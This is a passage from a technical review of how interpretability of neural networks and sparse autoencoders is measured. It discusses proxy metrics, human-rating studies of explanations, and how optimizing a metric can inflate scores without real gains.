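Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, compared the proxies with a theoretical prediction. They treat an SAE as a way of sending a compressed message. Its rate is the average number of active features, and its distortion is the reconstruction error. This resembles the description-length view, but they argue that rate and distortion aren't enough, because an SAE can do well on both while mixing several concepts in one feature. They therefore add a third quantity:

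polysemanticity = average of (1 − c²) over all features

where c is the feature's highest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, with any true concept. A feature aligned with one concept scores 0, and a feature halfway between two concepts at right angles scores 0.5.

They prove that requiring less polysemanticity can never lower the best achievable rate at a given distortion, and may raise it. Nobody can measure polysemanticity directly in a real model, so they check whether nine proxies from SAEBench follow the expected trade-off.

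When one SAE in a pair had a rate and a distortion no higher than the other's, they expected it to be more polysemantic. V is the share of these pairs that a proxy ranked the other way, so 0 is ideal and 0.5 is chance. A second statistic, ρ, measures whether the polysemanticity a proxy indicates falls steadily as rate and distortion rise, with 1 as the ideal. The table gives V and ρ for two kinds of SAE trained on the language model Gemma.

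| Proxy | V, TopK SAEs | V, ReLU SAEs | ρ, TopK SAEs | ρ, ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated explanation score | 0.89 | 0.99 | −0.68 | −0.63 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.61 | 0.86 | −0.15 | −0.40 |
| Absorption | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.18 | −0.23 |
| Feature splitting | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Sparse probing | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.19 | −0.30 |

None of the nine clearly followed the prediction, and the explanation score, which takes the most compute, did worst. Mencattini and colleagues call passing the test a necessary condition for a valid proxy, but their theorem doesn't justify that. The theorem is about the best possible SAE within given limits, while the test compares pairs of trained SAEs, which may not be the best possible.

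Suppose SAE A has 20 active features, an error of 0.10 and a true polysemanticity of 0.2, while B has 40, 0.15 and 0.3. A is better on all three, perhaps because its training went better. A perfect measure would rank A as less polysemantic, and the test would count this as a violation. The theorem still holds, because A also satisfies the looser limits that B meets.

The results are therefore weak evidence that a particular proxy is invalid, and may even offer some support for a common factor. On the ReLU SAEs, eight of the nine proxies had a V above 0.7, which means the sparser and more accurate SAE usually scored better on them. Mencattini and colleagues describe the audit as evidence of misalignment in current evaluations, not as a definitive measurement of interpretability.

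### Do the metrics predict people's judgements?

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared proxies directly with human ratings. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to an input that would change the prediction, such as a different odour that would make a model classify a mushroom as edible. In the study, 167 participants rated 85 explanations for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction.

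The ratings support treating interpretability as one quantity, since a single factor accounted for 74.1% of their variation. But participants answered all five questions about each explanation together, so their overall impression of it could have influenced every answer.

Seven automatic metrics, including how many inputs changed and how realistic the changed example was, generally correlated only weakly with human ratings, and the correlations varied between datasets. Using more metrics didn't reliably improve predictions of the ratings. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more, and fitting seven metrics to so few explanations also risks overfitting. The study is good evidence that none of these metrics can replace human ratings, but it doesn't rule out a moderate correlation.

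Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) studied eight versions of Shapley values in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. Shapley values explain a prediction by dividing it among the inputs, and each input's share is its average effect over different combinations of the others. The versions differ in what they substitute for a missing input. To test explanations on a practical task, the researchers had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, complete 3,735 case reviews, judging whether each case was a risk.

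Standard measures of sparsity and faithfulness didn't predict how clear people found an explanation or how confident they felt. No version of the explanations made people's decisions more accurate than they were without one, but explanations consistently made people more confident. A researcher who measured interpretability by confidence would have reported an improvement even though accuracy hadn't improved.

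Automatic metrics sometimes agree with each other. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) applied 17 metrics to 13 ways of explaining models that read documents. They found moderate to strong agreement among several measures of faithfulness and complexity, and identified two metrics as unreliable. The metrics that agree are less likely to be mostly noise, but their agreement can't show that they predict what people understand.

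These three studies evaluated explanations of individual predictions, so they apply only indirectly to architectures, but the overall evidence fits Lipton's view better. A common factor may distinguish very good models from very bad ones, but no single measure has predicted the others well enough to replace them.

### What happens when a measure becomes a target

Suppose a unit in a layer responds to two features that never occur together. Its activation is 1 when the first is present, 0.8 when the second is present, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that we measure interpretability by checking only activations above 0.5, and a unit passes if they all have the same cause. This unit fails because both features push its activation above 0.5.

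If training rewards a pass, it can reduce the second feature's activation to 0.4. The unit now passes, but a later layer can still recover both features from its activation h:

first feature = (5/3) × ReLU(h − 0.4)

second feature = 2.5 × ReLU(h) − (25/6) × ReLU(h − 0.4)

These give 1 and 0 at h = 1, and 0 and 1 at h = 0.4. If every unit in the layer changes this way, the score rises from 0 to 100%, even though each unit still represents two features. Elhage and colleagues suspected that something similar happened in SoLU models. Inspecting weak activations would expose this, but training could then favour another workaround, such as moving the second feature to a part of the network that the measure doesn't cover.

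SAE training is a simpler case. Suppose concepts A and B appear together on 30% of inputs, each appears alone on 5%, and missing a concept adds 1 to the squared error. The SAE can activate only one feature at a time. With separate features for A and B, it misses one concept whenever both are present, so its average error is 0.30, and a feature is active on 40% of inputs. With a single mixed feature that is active only when both are present, the average error is 0.10, and the feature is active on 30% of inputs. The mixed feature therefore improves both sparsity and reconstruction.

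Mencattini and colleagues show, under similar simplifying assumptions, that such mixtures are the best solution when concepts occur together often enough. They conclude that reducing polysemanticity without worsening rate or distortion requires different training data. Real concepts are not all-or-nothing or exactly at right angles, so this conclusion may be too strong for real SAEs.

Training on a score optimizes the score more strongly than choosing an architecture by it does. Training can adjust every weight to raise the score while increasing the main loss as little as possible, and hiding a feature may increase that loss less than separating it from the others would. Someone choosing among 20 finished architectures can exploit only the differences that already exist between them.

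Choosing the architecture with the highest score can still mislead. Suppose 20 architectures are equally interpretable, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest score will, on average, be about 0.09 too high. Measuring the winner again with new samples would reveal this overestimate, but not a systematic error. For example, if an architecture keeps its extra features in weak activations that the measure misses, the second measurement would miss them too. Choosing a test procedure by its results can also mislead. Drori switched to zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but the switch may have made them less faithful.

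Self-ablation falls between training and selection. Its loss rewards a model that works with few active units, but doesn't include circuit size or explanation scores. This makes the improvements on those measures more informative than if Ferrao and colleagues had trained on them directly.

Human ratings can have this problem too. Lipton warned that optimising for people's subjective demands could produce explanations that are plausible but misleading. The fraud analysts' added confidence suggests how this could happen, since a system trained to increase it could succeed without improving any decisions.

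### What proxies are still good for

Proxies are still useful despite these problems. They are much cheaper than experiments with people, so researchers can compare many models and repeat the comparison. Some are also very consistent. When Chanin scored one SAE five times with different random seeds, the automated explanation score had a standard deviation of 0.004, and an improved version of sparse probing had one of 0.001 to 0.002. He estimates that a single run can reliably detect a difference of 0.016 in the first metric and 0.004 to 0.008 in the second. For the least consistent version of spurious correlation removal in his summary, the threshold is 0.086. These thresholds account for noise in the test but not for differences between training runs.

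An architectural change is also less likely to improve several proxies by chance than just one. If a change had no real effect, and each of five independent measures had a 50% chance of improving, all five would improve only about 3% of the time. Agreement between measures is much weaker evidence when they share a weakness. Human ratings of top examples and top-and-random explanation scores both depend heavily on strong activations, so hiding features in weak activations could improve both. A rise in loss could also improve several measures at once, as may have happened with self-ablation.

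Researchers can make a set of proxies more informative by choosing measures with different weaknesses and keeping at least one out of both training and model selection. They can also test each measure on artificial data where they know the right answer. A metric that ranks a perfect SAE below imperfect ones, as spurious correlation removal did, is a poor target even if its scores are consistent.
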